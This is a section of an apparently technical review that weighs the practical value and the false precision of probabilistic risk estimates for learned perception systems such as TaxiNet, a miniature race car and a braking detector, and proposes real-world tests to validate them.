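### False precision and practical value

The main objection to these calculations is that a precise number can make a crude model look reliable. Over 40 movements, the pooled TaxiNet data give a failure risk of about 58% if the model treats position and heading errors as independent, but 31% if it uses a joint table of how they occur together. Reporting either result to a tenth of a percentage point would be misleading, since one modelling choice changes it by 27 points.

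Both figures lead to the same decision, because a system with either risk is unfit for use. A crude model is therefore more useful for finding serious problems than for approving a system. If it exaggerates the risk, engineers may spend time on a harmless fault, but if it understates the risk, they may put a dangerous system into service.

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing cared more about trends in the calculated probabilities than their exact values. They describe the method as potentially an important step towards the quantitative evaluation that AI certification lacks, and suggest that regulators could use the probabilities and confidence intervals to check whether a system meets a required level of safety. That check needs accurate absolute values, which the TaxiNet studies have not shown that their model provides.

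The case for using the method during development is stronger. Watson and colleagues suggest that their miniature race car may be acceptable on a clockwise track, where every turn is to the right, but that designers should improve it before using it on an anticlockwise one. The risk over four left turns rose from 33.8% to 80.4% when the car was very likely to start on the right side of the track. Designers can use these results to decide what to investigate first. Whether the 6.9% risk over four right turns is acceptable depends on the use, and few people would accept it for a car with passengers.

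The calculation can also show which images to collect next. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the confusion matrices to decide what data to add when the confidence intervals are too wide. Most of the sampling error in the 0.98% risk of exceeding the heading limit comes from the 211 right-pointing aircraft that the network classified as pointing left. Doubling the 1,972 images of right-pointing aircraft would narrow the margin of error by about 22%, whereas doubling the 7,035 images of straight aircraft would take more than three times as many new images and narrow it by less than 2%.

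Cleaveland and colleagues address false confidence by reporting wider ranges for the probability of safety. Besides running simulated braking tests with a real detector, they used a synthetic detector whose true detection rates they had set. The range from their full method contained the measured probability of safety at every bin width. When they left out the allowance for variation within a bin, the range contained that probability only when the bins were very narrow.

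The method also lets users reduce this allowance to suit their attitude to risk. At 70% of its full size, the ranges still contained the measured value in the synthetic test, but the proof covers only the full allowance. In a safety case, engineers should choose the setting before they see the result, so that they can't keep reducing it until the system passes.

All of these comparisons used simulations. Neither the TaxiNet studies nor the braking study compares a calculated risk with failures of a real vehicle, and Păsăreanu and colleagues propose further simulation as the next step in checking their models. A test on a real taxiway would be feasible for a system this unreliable, with a pilot ready to take over. If the bright-light risk of 0.9% is correct, 1,000 runs of 40 movements should produce about nine failures. Observing nine would put the true risk between about 0.4% and 1.7% at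 95% confidence, which is precise enough to reveal a large error in the model.
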